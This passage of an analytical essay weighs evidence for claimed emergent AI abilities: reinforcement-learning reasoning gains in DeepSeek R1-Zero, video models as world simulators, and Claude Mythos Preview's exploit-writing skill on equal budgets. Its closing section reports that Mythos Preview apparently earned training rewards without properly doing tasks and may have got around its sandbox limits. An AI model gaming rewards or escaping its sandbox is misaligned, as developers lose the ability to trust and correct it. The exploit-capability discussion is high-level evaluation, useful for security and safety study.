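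*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a starker change in an existing model. The researchers built a family of artificial problems that called for unfamiliar strategies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of them in 128 tries each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in several stages. Bad luck can't explain the earlier failures, because a model with even a 2% success rate on each problem would have solved most of them at least once. The paper also describes ProRL, an earlier project that trained a model for much longer than usual. The longer training extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model was weak, specifically puzzles with shapes made of letters.

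The two sets of results are compatible. When a model trains briefly on problems it can sometimes solve, it mainly becomes more consistent. Longer or staged training on problems it almost never solves can combine skills it already has into new methods. The clearest evidence for new methods comes from small models and artificial puzzles, so it shows that reinforcement learning can produce them but does not establish how often this happens in commercial models.

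### Which parts of DeepSeek's claim stand

R1-Zero's skill at mathematics is real. DeepSeek acknowledges that its contamination filter could have missed reworded AIME problems, but R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's training data ended. The claim that nobody taught the model to reason is true only in the narrow sense that DeepSeek gave it no worked examples during reinforcement learning. The base model's training data already contained many.

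The "aha moment" mostly fails as a claim of emergence. The base model already checked its work, reflection overall increased gradually, and the sudden rise in use of the word "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek raised its limit on answer length.

It is still unknown whether R1-Zero can solve problems that V3-Base could not. Early in training, R1-Zero already solved about 55% of the hardest MATH problems, and later 90%, so it had much of the ability from the start. But Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, which has about 20 times as many parameters as their largest model. To answer the question directly, someone would have to draw several hundred samples per problem from both DeepSeek models, using problems whose answers are hard to guess. Outsiders can do this because DeepSeek released both models, but it is much harder for them to check the conjecture that Anthropic trained Claude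 Mythos Preview on security tasks.

For many users, whether the base model could already solve the problems matters less than the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single try. A base model that is right 2% of the time will produce about five correct answers in 256 tries, but the user still has to find them. A programmer can run tests on all 256, but someone who wants advice on a contract has no such test. Taking the most common answer won't help if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

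Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps, since one mistake can spoil the result. It can also save money, because reinforcement learning is a one-time cost, while repeated sampling means paying for hundreds of answers to every question. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at about $202,000 in rented computing, not counting the base model.

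## Video models as world simulators, in demonstrations and in tests

A video model turns a written description, a starting picture or both into a short video. Companies introduce these models mainly by showing clips. A good clip may be the best of many attempts, as may a correct answer from DeepSeek's base model. Some developers claim that their models have learned how the physical world behaves without being taught. These developers hope to use them as world models, which predict how surroundings will change and could help robots plan.

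### Three claims and the evidence published with them

OpenAI announced its Sora model in February 2024. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) reports that video models show "interesting emergent capabilities when trained at scale". These include keeping a scene consistent while the camera moves, keeping track of people who leave the frame, and simulating the video game Minecraft. OpenAI says the model has no explicit built-in assumptions about objects or three-dimensional space, and calls the capabilities "purely phenomena of scale".

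The evidence consists of clips, and the report gives no success rates. It describes how well Sora keeps track of things over time only with phrases such as "often, though not always". One set of clips shows picture quality improving as training continues, but OpenAI published no measurements of the listed abilities at different scales, so its explanation for them is unsupported. The Minecraft example is also weak evidence of untaught skills. Sora produced it when the prompt mentioned "Minecraft", so its training videos almost certainly included the game.

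Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates scenes that a user can move through in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) wrote in their announcement, *Genie 3*, that the model's "consistency is an emergent capability", and contrasted it with methods that store an explicit 3D model of the scene. According to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*, the researchers didn't explicitly program the model to remember what it had generated. So "emergent" here means "not designed in", though the developers did design Genie 3 to take earlier frames into account when it generates each new one.

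The announcement contains recordings but no test scores. In one recording, the trees beside a Greek temple look the same when they come back into view. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back about one minute. The ability was not new, since Google DeepMind (2024) had described the previous version, Genie 2, under the heading "Emergent capabilities". According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*, Genie 2 could run for up to 60 seconds but often went wrong much earlier. Google at first gave access only to a small group of academics and creators, so few outsiders could measure how often Genie 3's memory fails. A simple test would be to turn the camera away for 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds, many times each, and count how often the same trees are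 there when it turns back.

The most detailed evidence came a month later from another Google DeepMind team. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) claim that the company's Veo 3 model "can solve a broad variety of tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for". Zero-shot means the model does a task from an instruction alone, with no training on that task.

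### What the Veo 3 researchers counted

Wiedemer and colleagues generated 18,384 videos, and 17,640 of them cover only seven tasks, including 8,000 for mazes. The team scored these seven tasks on sets of at least 30 pictures, usually with ten tries per picture. The other 744 videos illustrate 62 tasks, with one picture, one prompt and 12 videos for each. Roughly half of all the videos came from Veo 2, an older model included for comparison.

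For the 62 illustrated tasks, the researchers judged the videos themselves. The captions give a success rate for each task, and counting them up gives this distribution:

| Successful videos out of 12 | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | Sharpening a blurred photo, opening a jar with robot hands |
| 6 to 11 | 28 | Packing a backpack, solving a small Sudoku |
| 2 to 5 | 15 | Guiding a mouse through a maze, fitting shapes into holes |
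| 1 | 5 | Popping numbered bubbles in order, colouring a photo |
| No rate given | 1 | Interpreting an inkblot |

Veo 3 failed more often than it succeeded on 20 of the 62 tasks, including eight of the 15 that the researchers classed as reasoning. They treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. On five tasks, Veo 3 succeeded only once in 12 tries, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. A task that Veo 3 can do 10% of the time would produce no successes in 12 tries about 28% of the time, so luck may have decided whether some tasks counted as abilities.

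The success rate also depends on what counts as success. In one task, a person has to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The success rate was 92% if using a tool was enough, but 8% if the tool also had to avoid passing through the glass. In another task, the prompt includes "The objects fall down on the moon due to gravity", which describes much of the result. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises this problem for video models in general, noting that an apple may fall because the model has learned something about physics or because the text described the fall.

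Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts before the video model receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter probably solved the Sudoku. They found that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture alone, so the claim is stronger for those tasks.

### How twenty tries can make one good demonstration

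Suppose a video model gets a scene right 10% of the time, and a company makes 20 clips of it and publishes the best one. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the company has about an 88% chance of getting at least one good clip. If it does this for ten such scenes, it can expect good clips of about nine.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time can produce good clips for about nine scenes out of ten if the company makes enough clips of each scene and shows only the best. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would do as well with one clip per scene. Viewers couldn't tell the two models apart, but somebody using the first would have to throw away about nine clips out of ten. The company can also leave out the scene that never worked.

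Selection of this kind is normal in advertising and isn't necessarily dishonest. But neither the Genie 3 announcement nor OpenAI's report on Sora says how many clips its makers discarded, so readers can't correct for the selection. Wiedemer and colleagues were much more open. Besides the success rates, they published a collection of failures, in which Veo 3 couldn't tie a knot, complete a jigsaw or fold a T-shirt. In another failure, a falling glass landed upright without breaking. OpenAI had listed shattering glass as a weakness of Sora a year and a half earlier.

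### Best attempts and typical attempts

The most prominent Veo 3 results on the scored tasks are for the best of ten tries, a measure called pass@10. On 5 × 5 mazes, Veo 3 scored 78%. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model could reach this score by solving one in seven on a single try. The single-try rate would be higher if some mazes were much easier than others, so a user can't tell from the 78% how often one video will succeed.

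Allowing ten tries also raises the score that random guessing would get. In one task, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a photograph, and a program checked whether the number of animals, from one to nine, was right. Veo 3 got it right within ten tries for up to 93% of the photographs. Random guessing would do so 1 − (8/9)^10, or 69%, of the time. Veo 3 did better than chance, unlike Veo 2, but its 93% is less impressive given the 69% baseline.

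For tasks such as outlining objects, Wiedemer and colleagues also report the score for the best single frame. An eight-second video has 192 frames, so ten videos give 1,920 frames to choose from. The researchers point out that a user doesn't know in advance which frame is best, and they report scores for the last frame as well.

For visual analogies, the team used the most common of the ten answers instead of the best one. On analogies that involved rotating or reflecting an object, both Veo models scored below the 33% expected from guessing, and extra tries made the results worse because the models repeated the same mistakes. In *CollabVR* (2026), another AI model chose the best video for each of 72 reasoning tasks. Veo 3.1, a later version, scored 0.481 out of 1 with one try, 0.491 with two and 0.509 with four, a small gain for four times the computation. The tasks and scoring differ from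 those in the Veo 3 paper.

### Learning a law or copying the nearest example

The Veo 3 paper includes no scored test of physics, on the grounds that existing benchmarks covered the subject well. One of the most informative earlier experiments is in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), by Kang, Yue and colleagues. They trained their own models, with a design similar to Sora's, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. They used a simple simulator to make up to 3 million videos of coloured balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell. Given the first three frames of a video, the models generated the rest, and the researchers compared the balls' speeds with the correct ones.

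When a rolling ball's size and speed were within the range used in training, the largest model in the main comparison had an average error of 0.012, which is almost perfect because the measuring method itself has an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it. A model that had learned that a ball keeps its speed should have been accurate in both cases.

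Further experiments suggested that the models were imitating similar training videos. Kang and colleagues trained one model on fast balls moving in both directions and then tested it on slow balls. Some of these suddenly reversed direction, apparently because the closest training video showed a ball moving the other way. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

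Scale helped the models combine things they had seen separately. In a more complex simulator, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object. When the researchers expanded the training data from 6 combinations to 60, the share of physically implausible videos for new combinations fell from 67% to 10%. The amount of data also grew tenfold, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity.

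These results are evidence against the idea that scale alone will teach a video model physical laws, but they are inconclusive for Sora. The tested models had fewer than 500 million parameters and were trained only on simple animations. Commercial models are trained on far more varied footage, so fewer everyday scenes will fall outside their training data.

### Realistic pictures and correct physics

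Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested commercial models on real footage. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, which gave 396 videos. A model receives the start of a video, or a single frame from it, and must generate the next five seconds. The score combines how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move, and in the images themselves. A score of 100 means the two match as closely as two real takes of the same experiment.

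The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and Sora came last with 10.0. Motamed and colleagues also had a language model pick which of two videos was real. It was right only 55.6% of the time against Sora, close to the 50% expected by chance, so Sora's videos looked the most realistic. Across all the models, realism and physical correctness had no significant correlation. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the study is better evidence that a model can make realistic videos that get the physics wrong than that realism and physical correctness are unrelated.

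Sora's score also makes its problems with physics look worse than they are, because the model often cut to a different shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and the scoring penalises this heavily. Motamed and colleagues say their measures are indirect and may be too strict.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the 198 videos that the benchmark uses as test questions and found more faults. The prompt was unclear or wrong for 69 of the videos, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the auditors corrected these faults and changed the scoring, the equivalent of about a quarter of all pairs swapped places in the ranking of six newer models, including Sora 2. Small differences in score on the original benchmark therefore mean little. Two of the auditors also worked on the original benchmark and the Veo 3 paper, so Google DeepMind's researchers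 have supplied some of the best evidence against strong claims for video models.

### Tests of reasoning, and where the models of 2026 stand

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was the first detailed follow-up to the Veo 3 paper and came out within weeks of it. It tested six models on 59 tasks in 12 categories, including geometry, counting and physics. Each model made six videos per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the videos from 0 to 4, and the researchers averaged the grades instead of choosing the best attempts. Sora 2 scored highest, at 1.72, and Veo 3 scored 1.45.

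Veo 3's average includes scores as different as 1.89 for visual stability and 0.54 for following the instructions. It could follow short, simple paths but nearly always failed on long ones with many branches. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, though they see encouraging signs. The scores for individual skills are rough because each category has only about five tasks. The overall result fits the Veo 3 paper's figures, in which the mouse reached its cheese in two of 12 tries.

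Newer models still struggle with puzzles that take several steps. In *ViDecide* (November 2026), ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 solved between 0% and 20% of the puzzles, depending on the benchmark, and Veo 3.1 solved no more than 5% on any benchmark. Neither model had special training for the puzzles, and the judges accepted detours and minor errors. Each benchmark contributed only 20 to 30 puzzles, so these figures are rough too, but both models were far from reliable.

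*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent test of physics, measures what happens in each video and checks it against relationships that hold whatever the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing, whatever its speed and the strength of gravity. Two pendulums of equal length should swing in time, even if one is heavier. The team generated 1,280 videos, four for each of 40 such tasks with each of eight models, including Seedance 2.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3.

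The best model scored 57.76 out of 100, which shows that current models still break simple physical rules in scenes designed to make those rules easy to follow on screen. The score gives partial credit, and 15% of it depends on whether objects stay visible and continuous, so it isn't the percentage of videos that were correct. It also can't be compared with the 29.5 on Physics-IQ.

In *Apple-π* (2026), models generally did worse when a scene involved several physical laws in sequence than when it involved one. They also did worse on real footage than on simulated scenes governed by the same laws. A model that had learned the laws should be less affected by how a scene looks.

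Developers have begun to use such tests too. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports Physics-IQ results and human ratings. This is better evidence than a page of clips, but readers still need to know how many attempts produced a score. In *GEOPHYS* (2026), researchers generated 16 continuations for each Physics-IQ scenario and had a program select one. This is a legitimate way to improve a system, but the resulting score isn't comparable with that of a model given one attempt.

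### The developers' reply

Wiedemer and colleagues expect low success rates at this stage. They argue that even an occasional success on an untrained task is an early sign of an ability that further training could make reliable. GPT-3 also did worse than specialised systems on many language tasks, and general-purpose language models later replaced most of those systems. Wiedemer and colleagues add that their scores are a lower bound, since a better prompt might raise them. On the symmetry puzzles, changing the prompt moved the score by as much as 64 percentage points.

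Their best evidence is the improvement between versions. Within ten tries, Veo 2 solved 14% of the 5 × 5 mazes, and Veo 3, which Google released about three months later, solved 78%. Both models had the same mazes and number of tries, so selection can't explain the gap. A model is also unlikely to draw a legal path to the exit by accident. ByteDance reports a similar trend in *Seedance 2.0* (2026), where its own rating for prompts about physical phenomena rose from 1.92 to 3.31 between versions.

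An unreliable model can also be useful as part of a larger system. *Veo-Act* (2026) used Veo 3.1 to plan the movements of a simulated robot. The system failed in 28 of 90 runs, and 21 of those failures came from the generated video. That failure rate is too high for most practical work, but a robot's designer can learn more from a measured rate than from a demonstration.

The reply is convincing about progress on particular tasks, but less so about what the models learned without training. Wiedemer and colleagues did not publish a search of Veo 3's training data for similar videos. They suspect that Veo 3 separates objects better against a green background than a white one because of green-screen footage, so some of the skill may come from familiar examples. Two versions are also too few to establish a trend, and Veo 3.1's results in *ViDecide* provide no evidence that the gains on small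 mazes extend to harder puzzles.

### What a demonstration can establish

A clip can show that a model has an ability if success is hard to achieve by accident and the prompt doesn't give away the result. Veo 3's clips of small mazes meet this standard. Its clips of falling objects are weaker evidence, because the prompt specified that the objects fall. Sora's clips show that it could sometimes keep a scene consistent, and Genie 3's recordings show that it could retain a scene for at least part of a minute.

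Selected clips can't show how reliable a model is, however many there are, because reliability also depends on how often the model fails. To show reliability, the developer has to say how many attempts it made, publish the success rate for a single try and, ideally, let someone else judge the videos. To show generality, the model has to be tested on scenes that the developer did not choose. The evidence so far supports calling Veo 3 a "zero-shot learner" on many simple visual tasks, but a "reasoner" only on short puzzles, and often only after several tries.

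## Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill compared at equal help and equal cost

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it judged too skilled at hacking to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. The project's members include Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic gave them usage credits worth $100 million, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

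In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which makes Anthropic's technical case, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported a substantial leap over earlier models. They wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and said the capabilities emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

The claim covers two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program that could let an attacker in. Exploiting it means writing something that uses the mistake, for example to take control of a computer. A model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and the evidence for a leap is much stronger for exploiting.

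Results on either skill also depend on how much help the model gets and how much the tester spends. Carlini and colleagues put Mythos Preview on an isolated computer with a program and its source code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model could run the program to test its ideas. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and another copy then filtered out the unimportant findings. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

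The best known of these is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the fair price is the $20,000 spent on the whole search.

### Why reports of the Firefox test disagree

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, found a set of flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla then fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

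*How scary is Claude Mythos?* compares 72% with 1%, while other reports of the same test compare 84% with 15.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has the details needed to reconcile these figures. The test had 50 groups of crashes with five attempts at each, or 250 in all. Each attempt earned 1 point for a full exploit, 0.5 for partial control and 0 for no progress.

| What counts as success | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
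|---|---|---|
| A full exploit | 181 of 250 (72%) | 2 of several hundred (about 1%) |
| At least partial control | 210 of 250 (84%) | 38 of 250 (15.2%) |

Mythos Preview looks about 90 times as good as Opus 4.6 on the first measure and five or six times as good on the second. Exact-match scoring has the same effect on arithmetic results. Counting only full exploits is reasonable here, because a partial exploit is of little use to an attacker. But Opus 4.6 was already partly succeeding in about one attempt in seven, so the skill was not entirely new.

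Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, which Mythos Preview picked out even when its instructions started it somewhere else. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

The test program imitated part of Firefox but left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do, and other layers of protection. A success rate of 72% is therefore not the chance of breaking into somebody's browser. The test also gave the models crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered, so it doesn't measure their ability to find flaws.

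### Exploiting flaws on an equal budget

Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. If both models use about the same number of tokens per attempt, five attempts with Opus 4.6 cost as much as one with Mythos Preview. At Opus 4.6's success rate of 0.8%, five attempts at a Firefox exploit would have about a 4% chance of at least one success. Mythos Preview had a 72% chance on a single attempt, so price doesn't explain the gap.

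Harder tests from outside Anthropic show the same pattern. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two benchmarks led by university researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Every model had the same scaffold and up to 300 turns. Over six attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41. No other model gained full control with any of them using the shared scaffold, though one did with two flaws using its own private scaffold.

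The second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, and models get two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Even if Opus 4.6 had five tries and solved a different set each time, it would reach only 75. The totals rise to 226 and 36 when they include attempts that succeeded through a flaw other than the intended one, and five tries would then bring Opus 4.6 to at most 180.

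Anthropic ran the trials of its own models on both benchmarks. ExploitBench's makers checked the transcripts, and scoring was automated, which leaves little room for generous marking. ExploitGym's main results come from tests with some standard protections switched off, but ExploitBench left V8's own sandbox on.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

The best-known challenge to Anthropic came within days from a company called AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave eight small or cheap models the code containing one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

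Fort claimed less than the many sceptics who cited this as proof that Mythos Preview was nothing special. He gave each model the one function that contained the flaw and background on what that function does, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the function itself. He says the test doesn't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. He also asked the models only to explain how an exploit might work, not to build one.

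The FreeBSD flaw was also easy to recognise. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight models worked out the whole problem and another got part of it, even though the prompt directed them to the comparisons in the code where the mistake lies.

The most serious objection is that a program that answers "vulnerable" to everything would also score eight out of eight. After a reader raised this, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. Fort published these results himself and argued that they show why a model needs a good system around it.

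Fort then built a simple version of such a system, a scanner described in *System Over Model* that goes through every file in a project. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing, looks for flaws, and then checks each finding over several rounds. On the complete 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, six models found it in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they correctly reported no flaw in 17 of 18. This is a much stronger result than the first one, although Fort had still chosen a file he knew to be faulty.

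Fort also scanned all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and his team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest scores. Some were real and new, including one that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed and a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still uncertain. All of this, including the tests, cost under $100 in model use, not counting the time people spent on the review. Fort doesn't say whether the showcased flaw would have scored high enough for his team to examine it.

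AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so Fort's conclusion that the system matters more than the model suits its business. He published his transcripts and made the scanner free, so others can check the results, but the company chose which comparison to make.

Two other security companies tested whether well-known public models could find the showcased flaws, and got different results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* ran eight tests on each of five models, giving the model a whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. No model correctly identified the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* divided files into smaller sections and had more success.

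| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function and some background | All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, and one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |
| Fort, second test | A whole file, a briefing and several rounds of checking | Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs |
| Semgrep | A whole file and a plain request | Five models found neither flaw |
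| Vidoc Security | Files in sections | Opus 4.6 found both flaws, and GPT-5.4 found only the FreeBSD one |

Opus 4.6 failed in Semgrep's test but succeeded in Vidoc Security's (the last two rows). The failure therefore doesn't show that it lacked the ability, but it might have needed more guidance than Mythos Preview had to find the flaws. The missing comparison is a test of Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own scaffold on the same version of OpenBSD, where $20,000 would pay for about 5,000 runs.

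### Whether Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws

Anthropic has published one comparison of this kind, on other software. It runs each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and grades the worst crash in each run from 1 (mildest) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades. Mythos Preview caused 595 in those grades, a little over twice as many. It also caused ten crashes at grade 5, while the older models caused none.

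Mythos Preview's lead in mild crashes could disappear on an equal budget. Opus 4.6 could go through the whole set five times for the price of one pass by Mythos Preview, and the extra passes might find enough new crashes to close the gap. Nobody has published that experiment. The difference in budget is less likely to explain the lead in severe cases, but those require exploiting a flaw as well as finding it.

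The number of newly reported serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose sharply after the launch, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But these organisations also began spending far more on searching for flaws, with Anthropic's credits covering much of the cost. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

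A scan of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage is small. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement around the model was mostly marketing.

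Curl was an unusually hard target because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. Stenberg acknowledges this and adds that Mythos Preview might do better on other software. He never used the model himself. Anthropic's programme had offered him access, but it didn't arrive, and someone else ran the scan and sent him the report.

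Curl still had several security flaws left to find. Later in May, the *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) counted twelve confirmed flaws awaiting the next release, a record for the project, while researchers were sending in more than one report a day. A short list from one scan may mean that the scan was brief or unlucky. Stenberg doesn't say how many runs it included or what it cost, so readers can't compare it with the thousand runs on OpenBSD.

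Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on a common type of flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Mythos Preview came 15th out of 17 in the share of known flaws it found. A model that anyone can download did better at $4.29 a run. The comparison was uneven, because Mythos Preview was looking for many types of flaw at once and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. Semgrep also sells a scanner. The result is still a reason not to treat "finding flaws" as one ability.

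### Checking claims about a model that few people can use

At the time of Anthropic's announcement, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check that the report matches its fingerprint and therefore existed in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, readers can't tell from the fingerprint what the file contains, or even whether it is empty.

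Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. Developers had made 97 fixes and published 88 security notices.

We can't infer from the 90.8% how many of the other 21,119 findings are real, because the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Mythos Preview filters its own results, and Anthropic then sends the most severe findings for review first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, objects that without the false alarm rate of the unfiltered output, we can't tell whether the showcased examples are typical. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen findings would answer this without revealing any details to attackers.

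### Tests by a government institute

The most useful evidence about a restricted model comes from testers who have access to it but don't sell it, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI tested Mythos Preview on puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on the expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

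A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 came second with 16. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the limit was equal in tokens but not in money. Scores were still rising at the limit, so a higher one would probably have raised them further.

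AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The average number of steps completed is a better guide than the number of full attacks, because there were only ten attempts.

### Two versions and tests that were too easy

Soon after the launch, some commentators argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. The confusion arose partly because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and AISI's first results came from the earlier one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier version. The newer version completed it in six of ten. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no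 model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as six out of ten versus three out of ten would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. The stronger evidence that the newer version is better than GPT-5.5 therefore comes from harder tests such as ExploitBench.

Many of the early comparisons also used saturated benchmarks, on which both models already scored close to the maximum. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, and it solved every puzzle in all ten attempts. It also solved AISI's six longest separate tasks every time, even with a low token limit, and GPT-5.5 missed only one of them on some attempts.

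Epoch AI tried to avoid both problems by combining about 15 security benchmarks into one scale, treating the two versions separately and including the new, harder tests. Most of the benchmarks measure exploiting flaws. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

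Seven months is a large lead for such a fast-moving field, but the interval is wide and overlaps with GPT-5.5's. The lead measures how early the ability came, not how dangerous it is. A straight line through about a year of results is also only a rough guide to what would have happened otherwise. Overall, Epoch AI judges that the advance in exploiting flaws was real and that the practical gain in finding them is uncertain. It thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter, which would save people a lot of checking. In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better.

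### Whether anyone trained the model to hack

Press reports overstated Anthropic's claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks. Carlini and colleagues wrote only that they did not explicitly train it to have these capabilities. Their statement could still be true if the training included security exercises among thousands of other programming tasks, and any amount of text about hacking.

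The model had certainly been trained on some of that material. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions for doing so. They therefore put more weight on flaws that nobody had known about, because the model couldn't have memorized where those were, though it could still have practiced the task.

Some outsiders suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on security tasks. This is plausible because a program can easily check whether an attack worked, there is plenty of free software to practise on, and a company that tests its models for hacking skill already has suitable exercises. Mythos Preview also improved more at hacking than at most other things, as one would expect if its developers had aimed at that skill. But this evidence is all circumstantial, and those making the argument have no inside information.

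General improvement could also produce such an uneven result, because gains on single steps compound over a long task. If an exploit took ten steps, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 63% to 97% would raise its success rate on the whole exploit from about 1% to 74%, close to the gap in the Firefox test. Anthropic's index of general ability rose faster with Mythos Preview than before, although the company gives a wide range for the change. General improvement, which Anthropic proposes as the cause, was therefore present, but no experiment has shown how much it contributed.

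*Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* suggests a third explanation, that the model learned some of its hacking skill by accident because training sometimes rewarded it for getting around the limits of its practice environments. Several readers replied that these workarounds were probably too narrow to teach it much, and that good programmers need to learn little more to become good hackers.

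In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after noticing that the model was earning rewards without properly doing its tasks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the spring, the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the tasks used for Mythos Preview involved security.

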